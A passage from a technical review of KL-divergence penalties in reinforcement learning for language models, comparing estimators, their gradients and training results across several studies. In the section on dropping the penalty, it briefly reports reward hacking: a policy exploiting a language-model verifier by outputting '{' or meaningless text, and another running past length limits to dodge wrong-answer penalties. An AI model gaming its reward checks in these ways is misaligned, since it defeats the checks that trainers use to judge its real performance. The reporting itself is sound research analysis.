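Using k3 in the reward has a worse problem than the last row of the table shows. k3 is positive whether a response has become more or less likely, so the penalty also discourages responses that have already become too rare. If B had fallen from 10% to 5%, k3 would be 0.31 for B and close to zero for A, and the penalty would make B rarer still. The true reverse-KL gradient would make B more likely again. Sun and colleagues put k3 in the reward in their AlpacaFarm comparison, so its good win rate there is not evidence for using k3 in the loss.

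The two halves of k3's gradient add up to the correct gradient. The sum of the loss and reward multipliers is (1 − u) + (u − 1 − log u) = −log u, which is k1. In the example, 0.35 and 0.14 add up to the full 0.50, apart from rounding. Shah and colleagues note that using an estimate in both places gives the right gradient, but this holds only if the estimate's average is right. Using k2 in both places would give 0.75, the gradient of k2's biased average.

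k1's noise is also not a strong reason to avoid it in the reward. Subtracting a constant from the log ratio can make the gradient less noisy without changing its average, because ∇log π averages to zero. Tang and Munos suggest subtracting the average log ratio of the other responses to the same prompt.

Some software combines two of the formulas. Yao and colleagues describe an option called "k3+" in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models:

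k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

The function sg (stop-gradient) returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when computing gradients. The two k2 terms cancel in the computed value, which leaves k3, but only the first k2 has a gradient. The logged number is therefore k3, while the policy update is the same as with k2 in the loss. k3+ is a sensible choice, but it differs from plain k2 only in what appears on the training charts.

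### How strongly k3 holds a token in place

The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* works out GRPO's gradient explicitly. The update multiplies each token's ∇log π by A + β(u − 1), where a correct reverse-KL penalty on that token would give A − β log(π/π_ref). Liu and colleagues describe k3's version as a first-order approximation, because u − 1 is close to log u when u is near 1. Further away, the two differ greatly:

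| π/π_ref | log(π/π_ref) | 1 − u (k3 in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

For tokens that have become more likely than under the reference, k3's multiplier never exceeds 1, so the penalty reduces the advantage by at most β. At β = 0.04, that is at most 4% of an advantage of 1, whether the token is ten times or a million times as likely. Liu and colleagues add that this weakness shows up late in training, when many tokens have become much more likely. They accept that a milder constraint at that stage could sometimes be useful.

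For tokens that have become less likely, the multiplier has no such limit. The penalty can offset an advantage of −1 once u reaches 26 at β = 0.04, or 1,001 at β = 0.001. Such tokens are rare in the policy's own samples because u averages 1 there, so at most one sampled token in 1,001 can have a u of 1,001 or more. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient, the penalty on a single token is almost always much smaller than a typical advantage, though many small effects in the same direction can still add up.

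Most of k3's gradient can come from these rare samples. In the rare-token example, the average gradient on the token's logit is π − π_ref, or about −0.01, which usefully pushes the token's probability back up. But almost all of that average comes from the one sample in a million where the token appears and the multiplier is about −10,000, so most batches provide no push and an occasional batch provides an enormous one. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the multiplier equals the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy, which is about 100 in this example.

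### The optimum under forward KL

If training follows the forward-KL gradient, it approaches a different optimum. The objective is then E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π), and the probabilities must still add up to 1. Introducing a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and therefore

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Tang and Munos gave this formula and tested it on problems with 100 possible responses. With k3 in the loss, the policy approached the forward-KL optimum and remained far from the usual reverse-KL optimum.

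With the reverse KL, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. With the forward KL it grows much more slowly, and a wrong answer keeps a share of the probability roughly in proportion to β. In the two-response example, B's probability at the optimum is:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 0.04 | 1.0000 | 0.96 |

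The forward KL is the weaker penalty when β is large, so it allows more of the rewarded response, but it is the stronger penalty when β is small. This is because the reference gives A a probability of 90%, and the forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of A approaches zero. Whether k3 in the loss is weaker than k1 in the reward therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference.

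At β = 0.04, a policy trained from a reference that succeeds once in a million attempts would fail 4% of the time at the forward-KL optimum, compared with about once in 72,000 attempts under the reverse KL. A penalty of that size in the loss could therefore limit accuracy even after unlimited training, which changes an earlier conclusion about small coefficients. GRPO's standardization reduces the effect because it magnifies the reward signal as the success rate approaches 1. In the two-response example at β = 0.04, the standardized reward would raise B's probability from 0.96 to 0.9987.

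The choice between the two KLs hardly matters when the policy is close to the reference. Schulman notes that they agree to second order when the distributions are similar. If B's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.11, they differ by about 3%. If it has risen to 0.45, the reverse KL is 0.41 nats and the forward KL is 0.29. Tang and Munos think this is probably why k3 in the loss performed much like a correct penalty when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They expected larger differences in long runs that let the policy move far from its reference.

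### What a per-token loss leaves out

So far, each response has been a single choice. Real responses consist of many tokens, and early tokens affect the choices that come later. The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each position, averaged over the prefixes that the policy generates. The policy can reduce it by matching the reference more closely at each position or by favoring prefixes after which the two models already agree.

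The full gradient covers both. Using k1 for the whole response, it is the average of the summed log ratios multiplied by the summed ∇log π terms. In that product, the log ratio at each position s meets the ∇log π of each position t:

- If s comes before t, the log ratio is already settled when the policy chooses token t, so the product averages to zero.
- If s equals t, the product is the KL gradient at that one position.
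- If s comes after t, the product reflects how token t affects later divergence.

Dropping the first group leaves

Σ_t [Σ_{s≥t} log(π/π_ref)_s] ∇log π_t

A penalty calculated token by token in the loss keeps only the products where s equals t, even with k2, which has the right gradient at each position.

Suppose the policy and the reference both begin a response with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. After X they agree completely, and after Y their later tokens diverge by 3 nats in total. The KL for the whole response is 1.5 nats. Its full gradient with respect to Y's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.75, so a correct penalty makes Y less likely. A per-token loss has zero gradient at the first token, where the two models agree, so it penalizes the divergence only in the tokens after Y.

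PPO's advantages account for later penalties, but GRPO lost this when the penalty moved to the loss. The missing products are also why the new placement doesn't discourage length. A token such as "Wait", which may start another thousand tokens of reasoning, is penalized only for its own log ratio, not for those of the tokens that follow. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the lack of pressure on length as an advantage, while Tang and Munos, like Yao and colleagues, treat the same omission as an error in the gradient. If solving the problems takes longer reasoning, DeepSeek has a good practical reason to leave the products out, but the penalty no longer limits how far a whole response can drift.

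Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, restores the products. It standardizes the rewards as GRPO does, then subtracts β times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end of the response. GRPO's training code already has those log ratios, so the change takes about ten lines and no extra passes through either model. The sum uses k1. k3 is never negative, so without a good baseline a sum of k3 values would lower the probability of every sampled token, especially those with the most text still to come.

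The correction adds noise. In a 10,000-token response, the first token's advantage now contains 10,000 log ratios. If these are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum has a standard deviation of 30. Multiplying by β = 0.001 reduces this to a minor 0.03, but β = 0.04 gives 1.2, which is larger than the standard deviation of the reward signal. Tang and Munos found that subtracting a baseline and dropping the products with earlier log ratios each made the full gradient more useful, but they note that the two are difficult to combine.

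Applying k3 to the whole response would not solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the formula this way in its main text, with u as the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the entire response. In theory, this gives the forward-KL gradient, including effects on later tokens. But if the policy is 20 nats from the reference, a typical response has a u of about e^−20. The multiplier 1 − u is then 1 to eight decimal places, so the penalty behaves like k1 in the loss on nearly every sample, and the rest of the gradient comes from responses too rare to be sampled.

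*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and must approximate the probability of each response. Applying k3's exponential to those approximations made training unstable, so the paper switched to k2, which grows only with the square of the log ratio.

### Bug or design choice

Tang and Munos call the use of k3 in the loss a bug. They contrast this with *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper from about the same time by Yifan Zhang, Yifeng Liu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that k3 in the loss penalizes KL(π_ref‖π), but they discussed the penalty as one of several possible designs. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, though it is called the forward KL in most of the RLHF literature.

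Their best argument is that the whole penalty comes from a term added to reduce noise. Schulman noted that −log u + λ(u − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any number λ, and he chose λ = 1 mainly because it guarantees that the estimate is never negative. When this estimate is placed in the loss, the gradient of −log u averages to zero, so only λ(u − 1) contributes to the penalty. Setting λ to 2 would double the penalty and setting it to 0 would remove it, although the average measured KL would stay the same. A team that tuned λ for a more accurate estimate would unknowingly change the strength of its penalty.

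The design view also has some merit. The forward KL, too, keeps the policy near the reference, and it heavily penalizes dropping the reference's responses, which could suit a team trying to preserve existing skills. The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* also prints the multiplier β(π_ref/π − 1), so anyone who read it could see what the update would do.

*DeepSeekMath* justifies the term as an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) that is unbiased and always positive. Neither property carries over to the gradient, so "bug" is a fair description of what GRPO's penalty does. In practice, the penalty also isn't a true forward KL, because the per-token loss measures the forward KL at prefixes sampled from the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos observe that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any established divergence between whole responses. The penalty can still be a useful regularizer, but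 training results have to show this, because Schulman's analysis covers only the estimator's accuracy as a measurement.

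## Training runs that compare estimators and placements

The derivations give each penalty's gradient, but only training runs can show how much a wrong gradient harms training. Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

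For each prompt, the policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and a program checked the answers. Each response's advantage was its reward minus a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other four. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training used each batch for only one update, so the samples always came from the current policy.

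### Instability and collapse

| Setting | Average gradient of the penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at two of the four β | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

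The gradient of k1 in the loss averages zero, so the term should only add noise compared with a run without a penalty, but the noise can be large. At β = 1, the term pushes down the probability of every sampled token with a weight of 1, which equals the full difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

For Qwen, Shah and colleagues report instability at β = 0.3 and 1 in their main text, but at 0.1 and 1 in a figure caption. The main text is probably right, because there they also describe the runs at 0.05 and 0.1 as stable and similar to training without a penalty. The size of β doesn't help decide between the two versions, because Llama was unstable at 0.05 but stable at 0.1. Some of these outcomes were probably due to chance.

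When each batch was reused for four updates, every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed, while training with k1 in the reward stayed stable. Extra noise may not be the only cause of the collapse. The average of ∇log π is zero only over samples from the current policy. On samples from an older policy, minimizing β log π lowers the probability of whatever that policy produced, which moves the current policy further from it. Suppose the older policy chose response B 45% of the time and one update has raised that to 50%. The k1 term then pushes B's logit up further, with an average gradient of magnitude 0.05β. Multiplying the term by the importance ratio would restore the zero average, but common implementations leave the ratio out.

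Training collapsed with k3 in the reward, but the same combination gave a good win rate in Sun and colleagues' short LoRA runs at β = 0.02. The faulty gradient may do visible damage only with a larger coefficient or more training.

### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

The two stable settings reached similar accuracy on the MATH test set during training, and lower coefficients gave higher accuracy in both. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues evaluated the models on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH test set), MATH² (210 mathematics problems), and 396 college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU exam collection. They averaged the results over 32 answers per question and three seeds.

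k1 in the reward scored higher on every test with both models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. For Llama it was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences.

If k3 in the loss had scored 50%, a relative advantage of 19.06% would be 9.5 points and one of 3.65% would be 1.8 points. A score near 50% on 396 questions has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Comparing the settings on the same questions reduces the error, but Llama's advantage in the sciences could still be due to chance. Qwen gained more outside the training domain and Llama gained more inside it, so the results don't support the idea that a correct gradient mainly protects general skills.

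The larger problem is that both settings used the same β, which does not guarantee that the penalties were equally strong. Since lower coefficients gave better scores, a penalty that constrained the policy less at β = 0.05 would have had an advantage whether or not its gradient was correct. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Qwen checkpoints. The forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Both differences would appear if k1 had let the policy move further. But this evidence is weak because k3 in the loss reduces the forward KL directly, and they concluded that neither measurement explains the gap. Plotting accuracy against the reverse KL, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold scores, would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of a correct gradient.

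A further experiment gives stronger evidence for using the correct gradient. Putting either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, so Shah and colleagues trained Qwen both ways for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. k1 in the reward alone performed best in mathematics, while k3 in both places performed best outside mathematics. k3 had wrecked training when used in the reward alone, but it became one of the best options once the missing half of its gradient was included.

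Even so, the experiment can't separate the effects of two errors that come with using k3 in the loss. That setting penalizes the forward KL instead of the reverse KL, and it ignores how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. All three settings that performed better correct both errors.

In a test on code, training without a penalty worked best. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, in which a model reads a program and predicts its outputs from its inputs or the reverse. They allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens and set β to 0.1. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward tended to hurt performance. These comparisons use on-policy samples and a program to check the answers, so they mostly rank penalties by how little they interfere with learning. They don't test whether a penalty protects against a flawed reward model, which was its original purpose.

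The recommendation to use k1 in the reward also depends on the advantage formula. In Yao and colleagues' runs, training with k1 in the reward collapsed under GRPO's standardization, so the recommendation does not extend to teams that keep that standardization.

### Asynchronous training

Large training systems often generate responses while updating the policy, to keep all their processors busy. The responses then come from a policy several updates old, and the number of updates is called the lag. Shah and colleagues used a lag of 10 to train Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. These runs used β = 0.005, 16 responses per prompt and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

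Here, training without the penalty could become unstable, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss prevented this. Training with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward was unstable, as it had been in the on-policy runs. On MATH, the final model trained with k1 in the reward again outscored the one trained with k3 in the loss on every test.

The coefficient was a tenth of the smallest one in the on-policy experiments. With k1 in the reward, a policy 20 nats from the reference would lose 0.1 of reward, so a fairly weak penalty was enough to stabilize training. The theory explains the ranking less well here, because none of the four settings has the correct gradient for whole responses when the samples come from an older policy. With k1 in the reward, for example, the usual code weights each token by its own importance ratio, while the exact gradient needs the ratio for the entire response.

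### Close to the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with four responses per gradient estimate. They compared k3 in the loss with a correct reverse-KL gradient by plotting training reward against KL(π‖π_ref), which avoids the problem of comparing methods at equal β. At β = 0.001 the two curves were nearly the same, and other coefficients gave similar results.

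The penalties affected training even at such a small β. With k1 in the loss, which provides no pull towards the reference, training reached a given reward at the highest KL, whatever the coefficient. Stronger versions of the working penalties reached the same reward at a lower KL. The small β therefore doesn't explain why the difference between forward and reverse KL didn't matter much there.

The other experiment used on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for it. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, served as the reference. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started far from that reference. Training minimized the KL between the two and used no reward.

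With k3 in the loss, the student barely reduced KL(π‖π_ref). A correct reverse-KL gradient at each token reduced it steadily. The gradient for whole responses did better than either, and both noise-reduction methods that Tang and Munos tried improved it further. Comparing k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss combines the effects of two errors, which this experiment separates. Changing the direction of the KL made the larger difference, and counting the effect on later tokens helped further.

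The measure favors the correct gradient, since k3 in the loss minimizes a different quantity. The test is fair for a team that wants to control the reverse KL, but it is weak evidence of how good the student's answers were.

The starting point matters because k3's gradient is close to the correct one only when log ratios are small. If a 500-token response has a total KL of 10 nats spread evenly, each token averages 0.02 nats and a typical log ratio is about 0.2 in either direction. The two penalties agree for most tokens in that case. A student that starts out behaving like a different model will produce large log ratios much more often.

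The effect on later tokens also shrinks as the policy gets closer to the reference. A token's own log ratio falls in proportion to how far the policy has moved, but the expected KL of the tokens after it falls with the square of that distance. But this later KL adds up over the rest of the response, so it can matter in a long response even when the policy has moved little at each position.

Shah and colleagues found a clear gap at β = 0.05, which the policy's distance from the reference doesn't explain on its own. A coefficient 50 times larger than 0.001 should keep the policy closer to the reference and so make the two penalties more similar. But it also gives 50 times the weight to any error in the penalty's gradient. The held-out tests may also have shown differences that training reward did not, or the two penalties may have differed in strength at the same β.

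### Results at a coefficient of 0.5

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss, where their average gradients differ only in the direction of the KL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics prompts, with eight responses to each. They used fully on-policy updates and set β to 0.5, which is 12.5 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

k2 kept both models closer to the reference, with less variable rewards. On the 7-billion-parameter model, k3 sometimes earned more reward in the early and middle phases, but its responses were shorter and varied more in length. Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning ones. The table gives average scores in percent.

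| Setting | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Both working penalties removed about half of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement in mathematics. Using either one lowered the score by at least 10 points, while the choice between them changed it by 1.8, so at this coefficient the size of β mattered far more than the estimator.

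k3 also scored slightly higher than k2 in all four columns, although k2 has the correct gradient at each token. Shah and colleagues found the opposite order when they compared k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward. Unlike k2 in the loss, k1 in the reward counts each token's effect on later ones, which could account for the reversal. So could a simpler explanation, that k2 held the policy more tightly and a tighter penalty was worse in these experiments. Either way, the results don't support a general rule that a more correct gradient gives a better model at a given β.

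The general scores also depend on whether a model states its answers in a form the grader can read. The 7-billion-parameter model probably failed to do this before training, when it scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing among four options would give 25%. Training without a penalty raised the score to 81.7%, and training with k2 raised it to only 31.3%. Much of that gap may reflect how well each model learned to present an answer, not how well it could reason. Qwen2.5-7B, which Shah and colleagues used, is also a base model without instruction training, so some of its 19.06% advantage in the sciences could have the same cause.

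k1 in the loss behaved differently at the two sizes. With 1.5 billion parameters, its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. With 7 billion, they matched at first, and then the policy suddenly drifted further from the reference than it did with no penalty, although its accuracy stayed about the same. If a setting can look harmless at 1.5 billion parameters and drift at 7 billion, results in this range are a weak guide to models with hundreds of billions.

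### Longer responses

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with the recommendation to put the penalty in the reward. They found that a penalty on whole responses doesn't help in reasoning and agent training, where responses are long and rewards reliable, and they advise a token-level KL in the loss. They agree that k3 has the wrong gradient there, and they repair it with a small change to the formula:

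k3++ = (π / sg(π)) × k3

The fraction equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimate's value. But the fraction's gradient is ∇log π, so automatic differentiation now includes the half of the gradient that k3 in the loss leaves out. For each token, this has the same effect as using k3 in both the reward and the loss has for a whole response. They also propose a less noisy estimator that computes the KL exactly for the k most probable tokens and samples one token from the rest.

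Their full method combines that estimator with a reference that follows a moving average of the policy's weights. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions using a search engine, it raised the score on the HotpotQA benchmark from 29.7% with GRPO to 45.8%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised the score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. Because the method changes both the reference and the estimator, these gains can't be credited to the estimator alone. A reference that trails the policy also limits the distance between them, which should make the choice of estimator less important.

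Response length may explain much of the disagreement. k1 in the reward sums the log ratios of every token, so its noise grows with length. If the log ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, a 1,000-token response at β = 0.05 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.47 to the reward. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Over 10,000 tokens the noise would be 1.5, three times that maximum. The 1,024-token limit on MATH therefore favored k1 in the reward. A team training on much longer responses would need a smaller coefficient or a way to reduce the noise to expect the same advantage.

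## DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1: the penalty removed

During 2025, many teams training reasoning models dropped the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, published that January, still used a coefficient of 0.001. In March, two recipes set β to zero, and other teams soon built on them. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a modified GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, the version without division by the standard deviation. The teams that dropped the penalty gave different reasons, and only a few trained the same model with and without it.

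### The reasons for setting β to zero

DAPO argues against the KL penalty on the grounds that RLHF tries to change a model's behavior while keeping it close to the initial model, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from that starting point, so "this restriction is not necessary".

That argument is incomplete. A policy that has to move far from its reference will incur a large penalty, which is a reason to weaken the penalty but doesn't show that it is useless. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learned to write long chains of reasoning, with a small penalty and a reference that DeepSeek regularly replaced.

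Higher accuracy doesn't in itself require much divergence either. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that solves it half the time has a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats from the reference if it keeps the same relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong ones. With β = 0.001 in the reward, the KL penalty is less than 0.003.

But following that policy requires predicting from the first token which continuations will turn out right. In practice, models improve by writing more steps and checking more, which changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens. Small divergences at each token add up to a large total. The DAPO argument is therefore strongest against a penalty in the reward, which penalizes that total, rather than against GRPO's penalty in the loss.

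Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a better reason for removing the KL term. Reasoning models usually train on rule-based verifiers, whose checks, unlike a reward model's scores, don't depend on the policy staying near the reference. Liu and colleagues described this as "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". They added that removing the term may also improve performance, but they cited another team's work for that claim and assumed β = 0 throughout their own paper.

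Their claim is right but covers only rule-based verifiers. A verifier that is itself a language model can be exploited, just as a reward model can. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 20,000 examples to judge whether a response matched the correct answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it by outputting a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. Accuracy dropped and training eventually collapsed.

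A very small KL penalty would hardly have prevented this. If the starting model answers "{" and stops once in a million attempts, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from it. With β = 0.001 in the reward, the penalty would take only 0.014 off a score of 1. β would have to exceed 0.07 for this response to score lower than an ordinary wrong answer.

Rule-based verifiers also need suitable problems to stay reliable. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because its rules could not grade them well. DAPO rewrote its problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to read automatically.

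A policy can exploit the rules around an answer check even when the check itself is sound. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried ignoring responses that ran past the length limit instead of marking them wrong. The policy then exceeded the limit more and more often. Its accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but its overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues regarded this as a form of reward hacking. It probably happened because failing to finish a hard problem had become safer than giving a wrong answer.

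The third reason is that removing the penalty saves memory and computation, because nobody has to store the reference model or run it on every response. Liu, Chen and colleagues mention both savings, and Hu and colleagues mention the saving in computation, but neither team gives a figure.

By a rough estimate, removing the reference model saves a modest amount of memory and time. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter reference occupies 64 GB. Training the policy with the Adam optimizer usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, or 512 GB, so the reference adds about an eighth. The reference also has to run one forward pass over each response. A training update takes about three times as long as a forward pass, so if updates take 30% of the time and generation the rest, the reference adds about 10%. With LoRA, removing the reference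 saves almost no memory, since switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model.

Saving memory can't have been the deciding reason Hu and colleagues removed the penalty, since they used PPO with a value network as large as the policy. That network needs its own gradients and optimizer state, so it takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen reference model.

Mistral AI gave a different reason for training its reasoning model, Magistral, without the penalty. The company wrote that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless" of the penalty, so a reference model isn't worth the compute. This is consistent with k3 in the loss pulling only weakly on tokens that have become more likely.

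Mistral AI's reason, that the penalty is too weak to restrain the policy, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the penalty holds models back. A penalty that weak should also do little harm. Both can be true in different runs, or at different points in the same run, but neither is true of GRPO in general.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's three-way comparison

DAPO's results are impressive, but they don't measure the effect of removing the penalty. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%. The team then added five changes one after another:

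| Change, added to those above | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize responses that approach or exceed the limit | 41 |
| Average the loss over all tokens in the batch | 42 |
| Resample prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

No row in DAPO's table tests the KL term separately. The paper defines GRPO with a KL penalty and DAPO without one, but doesn't state whether the GRPO baseline used the penalty. If the baseline did use it, one of the other rows includes the effect of removing it. Otherwise, none of the runs in the table used a penalty.

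Hu and colleagues did isolate the penalty's effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO in three ways: with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. They compared the models on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Comparing benchmark scores instead of training reward was sensible, because including a penalty in the reward changes what the reward measures.

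Training with neither gave the best average score and the longest responses. The other two runs learned more slowly. Hu and colleagues plot these results but don't state the final scores or the coefficients in the text, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or whether a coefficient ten times smaller would have removed it. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained without a penalty, scored 81.4% on MATH500, 17.9% on AIME 2024 and 36.6% on GPQA Diamond, but they list no penalized model for comparison.

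The penalty limited response length whether it was in the reward or in the loss. DeepSeek had moved it into the loss partly to avoid discouraging long reasoning, but the run with a KL term in the loss still produced shorter responses than the run without a penalty. A plausible reason is that the base model writes fairly short solutions. Keeping the policy's token probabilities close to the base model's makes it less likely to write the "wait" or "alternatively" that starts another round of checking.

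Hu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a second model, a Llama 3.1 first trained on examples of long reasoning. The most stable run, which also had the best final performance, had no KL term in the loss. They also found in early experiments that a KL penalty in the reward significantly affected the model's reasoning. Some of these tests used different basic settings from the main runs, so they support the general finding but don't help measure its size.

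At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 without a KL penalty, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on the same base model, and took a tenth of the training steps. Training at this size can therefore be stable without a penalty. Removing the penalty may not have caused the speedup, because the algorithm, data and batch size also differed.

### How a coefficient of 0.001 pulled Skywork-OR1 back

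He and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and could already reason at length. They trained it in stages, limiting responses to 8,000 tokens in the first stage and 16,000 in the second.

Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty by running the first stage with k3 in the loss at β = 0.001, then running the second stage twice from that checkpoint, once with the same coefficient and once with β = 0. The reference was the original distilled model. In the second-stage run with the penalty, the KL fell rapidly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. Skywork-OR1 set β to zero in every stage for its released models.

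It's surprising that so small a coefficient had such a large effect. This is probably because the reward, on average, doesn't oppose the penalty on habits that no longer matter. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group of responses, so if a habit is equally common in right and wrong responses, the reward's upward and downward pushes on it cancel. The penalty's pushes don't cancel, since they are always towards the reference.

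Suppose the policy chooses a phrase 50% of the time and the reference chooses it 10% of the time, and that responses with the phrase are right 60% of the time and those without it 40%. The reward then pushes the phrase's logit up with an average gradient of 0.1. The k3 penalty pushes it down with a gradient of β(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.0004, so the reward's push is 250 times as strong. If the phrase later stops affecting accuracy, the reward's average push falls to zero while the penalty's is still 0.0004. Over enough updates, the phrase's frequency will return to the reference's 10%.

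This is also why the starting point matters. At the beginning of the first stage, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty has no gradient. Its pull toward the reference grows only as the policy moves away. A second stage starts with that pull already in place, because everything the policy learned in the first stage counts as divergence, whether it was useful or not. The reward has to keep offsetting the penalty for the policy to retain what it learned.

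The change in length limit may have removed one such justification. In a similar run without a KL penalty, about 40% of responses were cut off at the start of training with the 8,000-token limit, and the reward counted them as wrong. This favored shorter responses, and the average length, measured with a 32,000-token limit, fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Doubling the training limit makes brevity much less valuable, but the reference model's responses are still as long as before. The reward would then do little to stop the penalty from lengthening the trained model's responses again. He and colleagues don't offer this explanation and didn't test it.

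The Skywork-OR1 report describes another way a penalty can gain strength during training. Prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect add nothing to the policy loss, but they still add to a KL term. If 60% of prompts are like this, the penalty acts on two and a half times as many prompts as the reward does. The team therefore removed such prompts from its training batches. However, the formula given for the KL experiment applies the penalty to every prompt in the batch, so this effect may have contributed to the result.

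The experiment is good evidence against anchoring a staged run to its original model, at least with these settings, but weaker evidence against KL penalties in general. He and colleagues tried only one nonzero coefficient and didn't try making the first-stage checkpoint the new reference, which would have removed the initial pull toward the original model.

### GPSO's gains of 2.4 and 1.9 points

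A later study gives numbers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, trained models to choose between ways of reasoning. For each problem, their method (GPSO) samples responses under several instructions, such as to solve the problem directly or to explore several solutions. It then updates the policy with GRPO on the responses to the instruction that worked best. They trained two models with and without a KL penalty and averaged the scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

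| Model | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2 | 45.2 | 47.1 |

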